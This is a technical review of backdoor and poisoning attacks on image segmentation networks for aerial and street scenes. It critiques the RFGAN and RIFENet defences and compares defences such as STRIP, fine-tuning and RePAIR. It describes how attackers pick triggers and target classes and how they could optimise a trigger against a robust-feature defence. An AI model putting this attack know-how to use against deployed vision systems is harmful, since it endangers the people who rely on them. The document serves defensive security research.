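For UDD, the group shrank the training images to about a quarter of their width but left the validation and test images at full size. If the network received the test images unscaled, a car 20 pixels long in training would be about 80 pixels long in testing. For UAVid, the group reduced the images to 2048 × 1024.

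The group trained RIFENet for 2,000 passes through the data in batches of 16 images. To make up for the small datasets, it cropped and flipped images, changed their brightness and erased random parts. The group's own survey of defences lists such augmentation as a protection against poisoning, so some of RIFENet's robustness could come from the augmentation. For the ten networks it compared with RIFENet, the group ran the training with their authors' code and original settings.

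Each experiment ran 20 times, each time with a new random split of the images into training, validation and test sets. The tables give one number per setting and no measure of spread across the runs.

### Results on UDD and UAVid

The group compared RIFENet with five convolutional networks on UDD. The table gives their mean pixel accuracy (mPA) under the three attacks tested on that dataset.

| Network | Clean-label | Back-gradient | Generative |
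|---|---|---|---|
| AFNet | 20.74% | 17.93% | 15.45% |
| SBANet | 17.31% | 13.58% | 11.07% |
| MANet | 22.91% | 19.53% | 16.04% |
| SSAtNet | 33.12% | 28.57% | 25.92% |
| HFGNet | 31.35% | 26.63% | 23.62% |
| RIFENet | 85.71% | 84.18% | 83.10% |

RIFENet's mPA under the clean-label attack was 85.71%, and the next best network, SSAtNet, reached 33.12%. UDD has six classes, so labelling pixels at random would score about 16.7%. SBANet scored lower than that under two of the three attacks. By contrast, the original feature collision attack had barely changed its victim models' overall accuracy. The scores come from what the paper calls "poisoning sample test sets", so the test images themselves were probably altered, which could account for part of the damage.

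The attacks harmed the other networks most on small objects. Those networks labelled between 4% and 25% of vehicle pixels correctly, while RIFENet labelled 82% to 84% correctly. RIFENet's reported F1 and mIoU under the clean-label attack, 82.46% and 81.63%, seem inconsistent, because a class with an IoU of 81.63% always has an F1 of about 90%.

The group ran all six attacks on UAVid, which has eight classes, including people. The next table shows the mPA of RIFENet and of the ten other networks, half of which use Transformers.

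| Attack | Ten networks | RIFENet | RIFENet's loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3–85.4% | 87.59% | |
| Clean-label | 18.4–31.8% | 81.74% | 5.85 |
| Back-gradient | 14.3–26.9% | 79.83% | 7.76 |
| Generative | 12.5–22.3% | 78.36% | 9.23 |
| Feature selection | 10.6–20.2% | 77.65% | 9.94 |
| Concealed | 10.9–18.3% | 76.93% | 10.66 |
| Transferable clean-label | 8.2–17.2% | 75.82% | 11.77 |

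RIFENet was the most accurate network even without an attack. Under attack it lost between 6 and 12 points, while most of the others lost more than 55. The transferable clean-label attack did the most damage to every network. It reduced six of the ten other networks to less than 12.5%, the score for random labels with eight classes. The group says this attack did the most damage because it disrupts both shallow and deep features.

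A separate comparison with the five Transformer networks gives slightly different figures for the same dataset and attacks, such as an mPA of 76.62% for RIFENet under the transferable attack. In its scores by class, the Transformer networks correctly labelled 3.6% to 8.7% of the pixels that show people, and RIFENet correctly labelled 70.6% to 72.5%. People cover very few pixels in an image taken from 50 m, so RIFENet seems to have kept fine detail as well as the broad layout of the scene.

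### What each module adds

To measure each module's contribution, the group started with SegNet, an older encoder-decoder network, added the modules one after another, and tested each version on UAVid with the clean-label attack.

| Network | mPA | Gain, in points | mIoU | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet | 11.45% | | 6.12% | 15.97 s |
| With texture module | 25.86% | 14.41 | 20.95% | 17.65 s |
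| With structure module as well | 46.37% | 20.51 | 38.53% | 18.74 s |
| With global module as well | 75.42% | 29.05 | 70.64% | 21.83 s |
| With fusion module as well | 83.65% | 8.23 | 78.26% | 23.17 s |

The global module brought the largest gain, which the group takes as evidence that poisoned images do not easily disturb global features. But the group added the modules in only one order, so the test shows only what the global module contributes once the texture and structure modules are in place. In RFGAN's ablation, the group also tested each extractor separately, and edges protected the network better than global features did.

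As in the RFGAN tests, global context can't fully explain RIFENet's robustness, because the five Transformer networks also use it and had an mPA of only 8% to 26% under the six attacks on UAVid. Unlike their attention, RIFENet's global module adds the same summary to every position, but the group didn't test whether this matters.

The ablation doesn't include scores on clean images either, so some of the gain at each stage may come from better segmentation in general. That can't explain most of the gain, because the ten other networks scored at least 75% without an attack but only 18% to 32% under this one, while SegNet with the four modules scored 83.65% under it. This is also about two points higher than RIFENet's own score in the same test, although SegNet with the four modules seems to have everything RIFENet has except perhaps the layered loss.

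### Run time and higher poisoning rates

Adding the four modules to SegNet increased its prediction time by 45%. RIFENet was still the fastest network in the main tests, taking 16.5 to 18.5 seconds on both datasets. The convolutional networks took 17.3 to 29.0 seconds on UDD, and the Transformers took 21.6 to 35.0 seconds on UAVid. The paper does not state how many images these times cover.

On UDD, all six networks also took 12% to 19% longer under the generative attack than under the clean-label attack. A trained network performs the same calculations on a poisoned image as on any other image of the same size, so the measured time probably includes something other than prediction. Small differences in measured time are therefore weak evidence that one network is faster than another.

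The group also varied the poisoning rate from 5% to 90%, using the clean-label attack on UDD and the feature selection attack on UAVid. All the networks became less accurate as the rate rose. With 90% of the UDD training images poisoned, the other networks had an mPA of about 15%, while RIFENet's was still over 70%.

At that rate, only about 15 of the 145 training images are untouched. A score above 70% is still plausible for RIFENet, because a clean-label attack leaves all the masks correct and the network can keep learning from them. This would not apply to an attack that falsified the masks, because the false masks would far outnumber the correct ones.

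## What the tests of the two defences show

RFGAN and RIFENet both kept most of their accuracy in tests where ordinary networks failed almost completely. How much this proves depends on why the ordinary networks failed. A backdoored network should work normally until the trigger appears, but the ordinary networks in the RFGAN tests did not work normally even without the trigger.

### Ordinary networks that fail without the trigger

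One of those networks, LANet, had an mIoU of 62.84% without poisoning and 32.25% after training on data poisoned with BadNets. *Robust Feature-Guided Generative Adversarial Network for Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* lists both as B scores. If B stands for clean images, LANet lost about half its mIoU with no trigger present. The table shows the share of pixels that each network mislabelled, calculated from the pixel accuracies in the all-to-one tests.

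| Network and attack | Clean images, no poisoning | Clean images, after poisoning | Triggered images, after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANet, BadNets | 18.4% | 35.3% | 68.4% |
| MANet, HBA | 12.9% | 71.6% | 78.4% |
| CTMFNet, WaNet | 10.8% | 28.7% | 57.0% |
| WiCoNet, WABA | 21.8% | 78.5% | 88.4% |
| RFGAN, BadNets | 4.2% | 5.3% | 10.4% |
| RFGAN, WABA | 7.1% | 12.5% | 12.8% |

After the HBA poisoning, MANet mislabelled 72% of the pixels in clean images, and the trigger added only seven points. Nobody would use such a network. The original attacks did far less damage. Li and colleagues' black line lowered their networks' clean pixel accuracy by about one point. WABA-Mixup lowered the clean mF1 of Dräger and colleagues' fourteen networks by at most about 11 points, whereas WABA lowered the pixel accuracy of the five ordinary networks on Semantic Drone by 48 to 58 points.

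A very high poisoning rate could explain part of this. MANet's accuracy on clean images fell by 58.8 points, a loss it could have avoided by not responding to the trigger. Even if it matched every false label, the gain would offset this loss in training only if poisoned images made up at least 37% of the training set (0.63 × 58.8 ≈ 0.37 × 100). The other possibility is that the network memorised its few training images and did badly on new ones.

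The one-to-one results are even harder to explain. Such an attack should lower the IoU of only the victim and target classes. Before poisoning, HFGNet had an mIoU of 72.38% on triggered UAVid images, which adds up to 579 points over eight classes. Even if the IoU of the victim and target classes both fell from 100% to zero, the mean would be (579 − 200)/8, or about 47%. The published scores are 19.75% under BadNets and 12.36% under HBA, so HFGNet must have mislabelled several other classes too. On all five ordinary networks, one-to-one BadNets also lowered clean pixel accuracy more than all-to-one BadNets did, although it falsifies fewer labels.

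RFGAN presumably trained on the same poisoned data as the other networks and withstood whatever made them inaccurate. Staying accurate despite badly corrupted training data is useful, but it doesn't show that RFGAN can block a working backdoor. A backdoor works only if the network has learned to separate triggered images from clean ones, and most of the comparison networks had learned this poorly.

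### Two very different results for BadNets

BadNets had an ASR of 9% to 24% in the segmentation tests of Dräger and colleagues and 53% to 88% in the RFGAN tests. The tests define success differently, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Dräger and colleagues count every wrong pixel as a success. Every pixel is a victim in their all-to-all attack, so counting only the pixels that received the intended wrong class could only lower their figures.

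General damage accounts for some of the difference. Under the all-to-one BadNets attack, the five ordinary networks on UAVid mislabelled 32 to 46 percentage points more pixels in triggered images than in clean ones. Unpoisoned networks also did seven to nine points worse on triggered images, which leaves about 24 to 38 points for the backdoor itself. The range is approximate because the table covers two triggers but gives only one score per unpoisoned network. BadNets therefore seems to have planted a real but leaky backdoor in these networks.

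The rest of the gap probably comes from Dräger and colleagues' random training squares and all-to-all labels. Testing the same BadNets trigger and false labels on both kinds of data would separate these causes.

### Scores that rise under attack

Some of RFGAN's scores are better with poisoning than without it. In the one-to-one test on UAVid, its mIoU on triggered images rose from 75.64% without poisoning to 77.06% with BadNets poisoning, and its pixel accuracy rose from 88.12% to 91.62%.

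An innocent explanation is that most labels in a poisoned image are correct in a one-to-one attack, so training on stamped images also teaches the network to segment around the stamp. An unpoisoned network has had no such training. This doesn't explain the all-to-one HBA test, where pixel accuracy on triggered images rose from 92.34% to 93.17%, but a change that small could be due to chance. On Semantic Drone, the unpoisoned RFGAN was slightly more accurate on triggered images than on clean ones (93.64% against 92.86%), which also looks like chance.

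The tables don't report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of two or three points mean little. RFGAN's lead over the ordinary networks is much larger. It was 55 points ahead of the next best network on triggered UAVid images under the all-to-one BadNets attack.

### Attacks that RIFENet did not face

*Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Aerial Image Semantic Segmentation* claims protection against targeted and untargeted attacks but tests only untargeted ones, none of which plants a backdoor with a trigger. RIFENet's modules may suppress disturbances in an image whatever the attacker's goal, but the scores in the paper could not show this. Shafahi and colleagues made networks misclassify one chosen photograph while overall accuracy hardly changed. Similarly, RIFENet could have a mean pixel accuracy of 85% and still mislabel the one building an attacker targeted.

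It is also unclear whether the paper measures poisoning at all. The group lists no scores for poisoned networks on unaltered images, and it probably altered the test images as well as the training images. If so, much of the other networks' drop in scores may come from the altered test images, and RIFENet's advantage would be resistance to something close to adversarial examples. That is plausible, since the group had built networks to resist such examples before, but it wouldn't protect an owner whose training data has been poisoned.

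### Errors and missing spreads in RIFENet's tables

The comparison of all eleven networks on UAVid lists 66 drops in accuracy, one for each network under each attack. Nine do not match the scores beside them. Six of these are SBANet's, which are measured from HFGNet's unpoisoned score of 83.67% instead of SBANet's own 78.65%. Under the clean-label attack, for example, SBANet fell to 18.42%, a loss of 60.23 points, but the table lists 65.25. The other three errors are two points or less.

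These look like copying mistakes. Correcting them makes SBANet look about five points less fragile but does not change the ranking. In the UDD results, by contrast, all 18 mean pixel accuracies agree with the averages of their class scores.

The unreported spread across the 20 runs matters more. Three attacks appear in two tables, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores can vary. Under the transferable clean-label attack, DSegFormer scored 14.91% in one table and 8.23% in the other, while RIFENet scored 76.62% and 75.82%. Variation between runs could not plausibly explain a gap of 60 points, but it could explain RIFENet's lead of about two points over DSegFormer on clean images.

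The group's two papers also report different scores for the same unpoisoned networks on UAVid. AFNet scored 85.72% in the RFGAN comparison and 76.23% in the RIFENet comparison, and HFGNet scored 89.75% and 83.67%. The papers may have used different measures or image sizes. Either way, the set-up can change a score by more than RIFENet's lead on clean images.

RIFENet's abstract also claims better generalisation, which the random splits can't establish. The UAVid drone photographed continuously as it flew, so a random split can put pictures of the same street in both the training and the test set, and success on that test set doesn't show that a network will work in another town. *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing* (2021) found that adversarial training, a different defence, did not improve transfer to new places, so robustness to attacks need not bring better performance in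 unfamiliar places.

### Standard defences, adaptive attacks and replication

Neither paper compares its network with a standard backdoor defence. The RFGAN paper cites Neural Cleanse, spectral signatures and Februus, a 2020 method that purifies the input image and has a similar purpose to RFGAN, but the paper's result tables contain only segmentation networks. The RIFENet paper argues that adversarial training, data augmentation and the detection of poisoned samples generalise poorly because they don't change the network's architecture, but it doesn't test this claim.

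Neither paper compares its defence with fine-tuning on clean images or with pruning, both of which Lan and colleagues applied to segmentation networks in the same year. Most standard methods expect one label per image, which could explain leaving those out, but these two do not. Without such a comparison, nobody can tell whether a new architecture does better than a few extra rounds of training on trustworthy images.

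An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. The four triggers used to test RFGAN were not adaptive, because other researchers had published them before RFGAN existed. The tests of RIFENet were partly adaptive, because the attacker knows the network's structure and training images, and the paper includes a procedure for attacking RIFENet itself. Attacks that follow the network's gradients, such as the back-gradient attack, also adjust to RIFENet's modules to some extent. But none of the six attacks is designed to find image changes that the texture, structure and global modules would preserve.

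The RIFENet paper gives an address for its source code and offers the data on request. Running the code would show whether the network trains as described. Repeating the results would also require the poisoned images, or the exact programs that made them, because the researchers had to adapt attacks on classifiers to segmentation. Repeating the RFGAN results would require the triggers, the poisoning rate, and the victim and target classes. No independent replication of either defence appears to have been published.

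### Would robust features make a network ignore a trigger?

Neither network is trained to ignore the trigger, so the defence has to make the trigger hard to detect.

Suppose an attacker relabels a share $\rho$ of the cars as road and marks their images with a trigger. After filtering, a trace of the trigger survives in a share $h$ of the triggered images, and something that looks like it appears in a share $f$ of the clean ones. Among the cars seen together with the trace, the share with a false label is

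$$\frac{\rho h}{\rho h + (1-\rho) f}$$

A network that fits these data well labels such cars as road when this share exceeds one half, which happens when

$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the trace must be more than nine times as common in triggered images as in clean ones for the backdoor to work. If it appears in 60% of triggered images ($h$) and 5% of clean ones ($f$), the ratio is 12, and 57% of the cars seen with the trace carry the false label. The backdoor works on 60% of triggered images, but the network also misses the cars in 5% of clean ones. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so the network would do better to ignore a trace with a ratio of 12. At 30%, a ratio of 2.4 is enough.

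A filter therefore doesn't have to remove every trace of a trigger, which is a point in favour of robust features. But the filter protects less well as the attacker poisons more images, so a result at one poisoning rate may not hold at a higher one.

WaNet failed against the scene classifiers of Dräger and colleagues, which is some evidence that the principle works. However, at a poisoning rate of 30%, the attack still lowered ResNet18's clean accuracy on AID by about 18 points. RFGAN lost only about one to six points of clean pixel accuracy on UAVid. A low poisoning rate would explain this small loss, but it would make the collapse of the ordinary networks even more puzzling.

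### Triggers that are themselves robust features

Global features are poor at filtering out a global trigger, such as the colour shift in *Color Backdoor*. Suppose the attacker makes every pixel 10 levels brighter, and random noise varies each pixel by about 20. The noise hides the shift in any one pixel, but averaging over 2,048 independent positions reduces the noise to about 0.4 and leaves the shift at 10. This makes the trigger easier for the model to detect, though natural differences in brightness between scenes may still hide it. RIFENet's global module would add this average to every position.

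Edge filters, by contrast, respond little to uniform or gradual changes in brightness. The Sobel filter's weights add up to zero, so a uniform shift does not affect its output. If brightness rises steadily by 64 levels across 1,024 pixels, the response changes by only 0.5, compared with 320 for the roof outline in the earlier example. A filter that rescales each image by its strongest edge could also cancel much of the weakening of edges that WABA causes.

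RFGAN's published result against WABA, an ASR of about 3% on Semantic Drone, supports the edge argument. But RFGAN also has a global extractor, which should preserve a change in tint, and the network should then learn from the poisoned masks to respond to it. Perhaps the extractor normalises the tint away. The ablation doesn't show whether this happens, because it reports one score per dataset rather than one for each attack. If the edge argument is right, a version with only global features should fail against WABA, and one with only edge features should do worst against the white square.

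An attacker who expects an edge filter can put the trigger into the edges. The high-frequency version of WABA does this and worked well with the Mixcut trigger on UC Merced scenes, though Dräger and colleagues didn't test it on segmentation.

A natural object used as a trigger poses a more basic problem, because no filter can remove it without making the map worse. A swimming pool, for example, has an outline, a texture and a fixed place in the layout of a garden, and a segmentation network has to recognise pools. If the attacker mislabels buildings wherever there is a pool, as Li and colleagues did with people and walls, the trigger is a robust feature.

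### A decisive test

A useful test would start with an attack that is known to work, such as WABA-Mixup on PSPNet, which reached an ASR of 85% on Vaihingen and lowered clean mF1 by less than one point. It should then use a one-to-one attack, which is the more realistic threat. Under each attack, the ordinary network should lose no more than about two points on clean images, and its ASR should be far above that of an unpoisoned network on the same triggered images. If either condition isn't met, the experiment can't show whether a defence stops backdoors.

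The main comparison would run as follows:

1. Train PSPNet, RFGAN and RIFENet on the same clean images and on the same poisoned ones, with identical augmentation.
2. Test every network on clean and on triggered images, from places that do not appear in the training set.
3. Report the accuracy of each class, the share of victim pixels that receive the target class, and the same share for the unpoisoned networks.
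4. Fine-tune the poisoned PSPNet on a small set of clean images and test it in the same way.
5. Repeat everything with at least five random starts and publish the spread.

Training three networks on two training sets, with five starts each, takes 30 runs for each attack and poisoning rate, plus the fine-tuning. Testing poisoning rates of 1%, 10% and 30% would show whether the protection weakens as the calculation predicts. The tests also need a version of RFGAN that segments its edge features directly, without the generator.

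The attacks should include a stamped square, both versions of WABA, a colour shift and a natural object. Then comes an attack designed for the defence. With $r(x)$ for the features that the defence extracts from an image $x$, and $x \oplus t$ for the image with trigger $t$, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{t}\; \Big\| \mathbb{E}_x\big[r(x \oplus t) - r(x)\big] \Big\|_2$$

while keeping the change to the image below a fixed limit. This finds a trigger that shifts the robust features in the same direction in every image, which makes it easy to learn. The attacker can compute it on a stand-in copy of the defence trained on similar data.

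The case for robust features would be strong if RFGAN or RIFENet kept the ASR near that of an unpoisoned network even against the optimised trigger. If they stopped only the stamped square and the usual WABA, they would still be useful against attackers who don't know which defence the owner has chosen. If fine-tuned PSPNet did equally well, an owner with some trustworthy images would have little reason to adopt a special architecture.

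The easiest check is to train RIFENet and HFGNet on the group's poisoned images and score both on unaltered test images. This requires no new attack, but the RIFENet code has to run. If HFGNet were nearly as accurate as before, the large losses in the paper would have come mostly from the altered test images.

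## Standard backdoor defences tried on segmentation and on satellite images, 2024 to 2026

Two groups have extensively tested the standard backdoor defences that are missing from the RFGAN and RIFENet papers. In 2024, Islam and colleagues tested eight on networks that assign one label to each satellite image, and in March 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested six on segmentation networks for street scenes.

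### Six kinds of segmentation backdoor

Most earlier segmentation attacks made objects disappear into the background. Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by whether the victim and target are countable objects, such as cars, or background, such as road and sky. This gives four types, for which they chose these pairs of classes:

- object to background: cars become road;
- object to object: cars become people;
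- background to object: the model sees cars on an empty road;
- background to background: sidewalk becomes road.

Two further types of backdoor attack are more selective. An instance-level attack, such as the Object-level Backdoor Attack, changes only the object that carries the trigger. A conditional attack also requires the scene to have a certain property, so that a trigger works on a red car but not on a blue one. The published scores for the conditional attack don't show whether triggered cars of other colours kept their label, so it is unclear whether the attack depends on colour as intended.

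Buildings count as background in this scheme, so an attacker who wants a house to vanish into the trees would use a background-to-background attack.

### Choosing the trigger and the classes

The attacker designs the trigger on a stand-in network. The trigger has five settings (shape, size, position, number and intensity), each with a short list of options. Trying every combination would take too long, so the attacker mixes the options and adjusts the mixture by gradient descent. Option $i$ of a setting gets the weight

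$$\eta_i = \frac{\exp\big((\mathcal{G}_i + \log \xi_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\mathcal{G}_j + \log \xi_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\xi_i$ is the option's current probability, $\mathcal{G}_i$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature that falls during the search. Suppose circle, triangle, square and logo have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the noise, those are also their weights at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the circle's weight is 0.95. The mixture thus gradually turns into a single choice.

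The search for trigger settings seems to matter little. For turning cars into people, it selected a triangle at an intensity of 0.6, but the main result is identical to the one listed for a circle at 0.4. In that attack, all four shapes had an attack success rate of about 93%. The number of triggers mattered more when the victim was a large area. One trigger turned 49% of the sidewalk into road, and five turned 93%.

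To choose the classes, the attacker averages the stand-in network's features over all pixels of each class and looks for two classes whose averages are close. Building and vegetation were the closest pair in street scenes, followed by car and road. But the target class made little difference in the tests, where cars could become any of eleven background classes with an ASR of 91% to 94%. The ASR varied much more with the victim class. With road as the target, it was 94% for cars, 75% for people, 41% for riders and 1% for trains, which are rare in the data. An attacker may therefore find it hard to hide a rare class, such as swimming pools, in an aerial dataset.

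### Success rates and clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes with 10,000 annotated images. The table gives the ASR on ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, at five poisoning rates.

| Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to person | 89.4% | 92.1% | 93.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |
| Car to road | 87.9% | 92.6% | 94.3% | 94.1% | 94.2% |
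| Road to car | 93.5% | 96.2% | 98.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| Sidewalk to road | 90.0% | 91.5% | 93.2% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| Instance-level | 85.3% | 88.9% | 90.8% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Conditional | 86.2% | 89.6% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 93.8% |

Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the main experiments, whose scores match the 20% column, and not for each poisoning rate. ConvNeXt-T had an mIoU of 63.2% without poisoning and between 62.6% and 63.1% after the first four attacks. DeepLabV3 lost two to three points. PSPNet lost up to about ten, falling from 58.9% to 49.1% when the attack turned sidewalk into road. Zhang and colleagues call the clean accuracy comparable to that of unpoisoned networks, but a model's owner would probably notice a ten-point loss.

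The attacks also worked on three Transformer networks, with an ASR between 89% and 98%.

### Six defences on street scenes

Three of the six defences try to remove the backdoor: fine-tuning, pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL). Fine-tuning and pruning were run much as in Lan and colleagues' tests. ABL looks for training images whose loss is unusual, separates them and retrains the network. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after each defence, including on three older attacks.

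| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuned, 1% clean data | 5% | 10% | 10% of channels pruned | ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor (black line) | 18.2% | 17.9% | 16.5% | 14.2% | 17.5% | 15.9% |
| Object-free | 78.6% | 75.9% | 48.9% | 31.2% | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| Influencer | 83.1% | 80.2% | 52.6% | 38.7% | 82.0% | 71.8% |
| Car to person | 93.5% | 92.9% | 60.7% | 49.0% | 93.4% | 78.0% |
| Car to road | 94.3% | 90.5% | 62.0% | 52.9% | 93.4% | 77.5% |
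| Road to car | 98.4% | 97.6% | 72.3% | 58.1% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
| Sidewalk to road | 93.2% | 91.9% | 68.5% | 56.3% | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| Instance-level | 90.8% | 89.2% | 65.1% | 51.8% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| Conditional | 92.0% | 90.7% | 67.2% | 53.9% | 90.9% | 85.7% |

Fine-tuning did best, but even with 10% clean data it only about halved the new attacks' success. That 10% is hundreds of trustworthy street scenes in BDD100K, but only one image in Vaihingen. Pruning did almost nothing, as Lan and colleagues had also found. ABL lowered the mIoU on clean images to between 52% and 59%. Zhang and colleagues say ABL mitigated the hidden backdoor attack, but that attack had barely worked before the defence was applied.

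The other three defences try to recognise triggered images:

- STRIP overlays other pictures on the input. If a trigger controls the output, the prediction should stay confident whatever the overlay shows.
- TeCo damages the image in 15 ways, such as blur, noise and compression. A backdoored prediction should survive some kinds of damage much better than others.
- Beatrix looks for unusual correlations between the network's internal features, comparing each image with others of its class.

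STRIP found at most 11% of the triggered images. TeCo found between 12% and 38% at its most sensitive setting and none at its strictest. Beatrix found at most 20%, except when it used the features of cars and found 55% of the images in which sidewalk was labelled as road. The published accuracy implies that it also flagged 24 of the 100 clean images in that test.

Zhang and colleagues report each detector's AUC, the chance that it rates a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one. Most values are close to 0.5, which is equivalent to random guessing. But TeCo's reported AUC changes with the detection threshold, and a true AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. The detectors might therefore separate triggered images from clean ones somewhat better than these figures suggest.

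### Why whole-image scores miss a local change

To use STRIP on segmentation, Zhang and colleagues measured the uncertainty (entropy) of each pixel's prediction and combined the values into one score per image. Suppose the score is an average that is 0.50 for a typical clean scene and varies by about 0.05 between scenes. If cars cover 5% of the image and the trigger removes all uncertainty about them, the average falls to 0.475, which is well within the normal variation. In an aerial image with cars on 2% of the pixels, it would fall only to 0.49. A classifier predicts one label for the whole image, so the same trigger would remove all the uncertainty that STRIP measures.

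TeCo has a similar problem, because it compares whole label maps by their mIoU. With 19 classes, a 100-point change in one class's IoU moves the mean by only about five points. Beatrix needs one class per image, so Zhang and colleagues used the class that covered the most pixels. In street scenes this is often road, even when the attack concerns cars. ABL flags images by their loss, most of which comes from correctly labelled pixels.

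Size can't fully explain this, since the detectors also missed most attacks on road and sidewalk. STRIP's overlays may hide the victim as well as the trigger. A one-to-one backdoor only works where the network still recognises the victim, so the network's output wouldn't stay constant under every overlay.

Scoring each region separately would be a natural improvement, but the defender would need region outlines from a source other than the attacked network. That network labels the car as road, so its label map contains no car region to score. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because the defender doesn't have to find the triggered images or regions.

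### Repairing the label map pixel by pixel

RePAIR, which Brosch and Maag published in October 2026, looks for the missing car inside the network. They describe a backdoor as moving probability from the victim class $v$ to the target class $t$:

$$q = p^{\star} + \xi\,(e_t - e_v)$$

Here $p^{\star}$ holds the class probabilities that a pixel would have without the trigger, $q$ those it has with it, and $\xi$ the amount moved. The vectors $e_t$ and $e_v$ pick out the two classes. If a pixel should be 80% car and 15% road, road overtakes car once $\xi$ exceeds 0.325. RePAIR tries to move this probability back, using traces of the car that survive in earlier layers. It leaves the network's weights unchanged and needs no labels. For a convolutional network it works roughly as follows:

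1. Run a pool of unlabelled images through the network and average the encoder's features for each predicted class.
2. Give every pixel a second label, the class whose average its features most resemble.
3. Look for a pair of classes that disagree consistently, such as pixels with the features of cars that the network outputs as road.
4. Discard images with suspiciously weak traces of the victim class and keep the rest as a reference. If too few remain, make no repairs.
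5. In new images, mark pixels with this disagreement, move their features towards those of reference cars and compute the output again.
6. Undo any new road pixels that appear outside the marked area.

Brosch and Maag tested RePAIR on Cityscapes against eight attacks, including four from Zhang and colleagues. They also tested Segment Cleanse, which Mao, Qian and colleagues adapted from Neural Cleanse for segmentation. The table gives the ASR on a DeepLabV3+ network for the four attacks from Zhang and colleagues. The last column gives the benign mIoU averaged over all eight attacks, presumably measured without a trigger.

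| Defence | Car to road | Car to person | Road to car | Sidewalk to road | Benign mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 97.0% | 96.9% | 96.8% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.4% | 81.9% | 86.4% | 97.7% | 37.7% |
| Pruning | 96.6% | 96.6% | 97.6% | 97.3% | 72.4% |
| Segment Cleanse | 3.3% | 94.2% | 96.9% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| ABL | 17.3% | 90.4% | 86.2% | 92.2% | 41.0% |
| RePAIR | 2.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 7.9% | 74.5% |

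Fine-tuning stopped most of the car-to-road attack here, but it also halved the network's accuracy across the eight attacks. Zhang and colleagues report only the attack success rate after fine-tuning, so their networks may have lost a similar amount of accuracy. Segment Cleanse shows that reconstructing the trigger can work in segmentation when the defender adapts the search to objects, though the method failed on two of the four attacks.

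On SegFormer, RePAIR lowered the attack success rate to at most 0.54%, but the mIoU on clean images was 3.5 points lower than without a defence. On PASCAL VOC, 5% to 20% of the victim pixels were still classified as the target class. The attacks on ADE20K were too weak to test a defence.

RePAIR already works on masks, but it would be harder to apply to aerial images. Its third step presumably needs some triggered images in the pool, because a dormant backdoor causes no disagreement. Grey roofs that the network mistakes for road could also look like an attack. If the encoder shrinks the grid eightfold in each dimension, a car in Vaihingen covers about 16 positions, but a car at 0.3 m per pixel covers only one or two, leaving few features to compare.

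### Eight defences on satellite scenes

Islam and colleagues used EuroSAT, an easier setting for defenders because each image has a single label. They stamped white squares from 2 × 2 to 10 × 10 pixels on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as river. When the square was in all 13 bands, the ASR was 100% at every size and clean accuracy barely changed.

Five of the eight defences try to reconstruct the trigger: Neural Cleanse, TABOR, DeepInspect, GangSweep and Pixel Backdoor. The other three are activation clustering, fine-pruning and STRIP. Neural Cleanse detected five of nine trigger sizes on an EfficientNet and did worse on the other three networks. TABOR, DeepInspect, Pixel Backdoor and activation clustering together succeeded in 6 of 36 tests on a small convolutional network. The next table shows how many of the nine trigger sizes the other defences succeeded against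 on the same network. The important bands are those the network relied on most to recognise rivers.

| Defence | All bands | Less important bands | Important bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GangSweep | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| STRIP | 6 | 5 | 3 |

STRIP did better against the sub-band attack than the abstract suggests. The abstract says that no method could defend against the attack, but Islam and colleagues counted STRIP as failing whenever its error rate exceeded 1%. Five of its six failures in the important bands had error rates between 1.3% and 7.4%. STRIP therefore often worked well on single-label satellite scenes, although the version for segmentation did no better than chance.

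They also tested a defender who already knows that river is the target and unlearns the backdoor using the trigger that Neural Cleanse reconstructed. The ASR fell to between 10% and 54% when the square was in the less important bands, but stayed above 70% for eight of the nine sizes when it was in the important bands. The lowest values probably mean the defence fully succeeded, because about a tenth of the images show rivers anyway.

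To work on aerial masks, the five reconstruction methods would have to search over pairs of classes, and activation clustering would have to group regions instead of whole images. STRIP would need a score for each region, and fine-pruning would need a separate ranking of neurons for each class.

### Learning features without labels

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Defense for Remote Sensing Scene Classification Model Via Distributed Contrastive Learning*, apply a different idea to satellite scenes. Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. In its common form, it makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and recolouring, and minimises

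$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(s(z_i, z_i')/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(z_i, z_j')/\tau\big)}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are the network's features for the two copies of image $i$, $s$ measures their similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when the copies resemble each other more than they resemble other images.

A trigger can still influence features that a network learns this way, even though false labels can't. If a white square falls outside one of the two crops, training encourages the network to ignore it, but a trigger that covers the whole image, like WABA's, appears in both. The network may then group the triggered images together, and a classifier later trained on the false labels could learn the backdoor from that group.

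For segmentation, the method would have to compare pixels or small regions instead of whole images. The defender would also need trustworthy masks to train the decoder.

### Guarantees from voting

The defences so far come without a guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) offers one for classifiers. The defender divides the training set into $k$ separate groups, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. An attacker who adds one image changes one group and therefore at most one vote. If the winning class has $n_1$ votes and its closest rival $n_2$, the result can't change as long as the number of added and removed images is at most

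$$\frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2}$$

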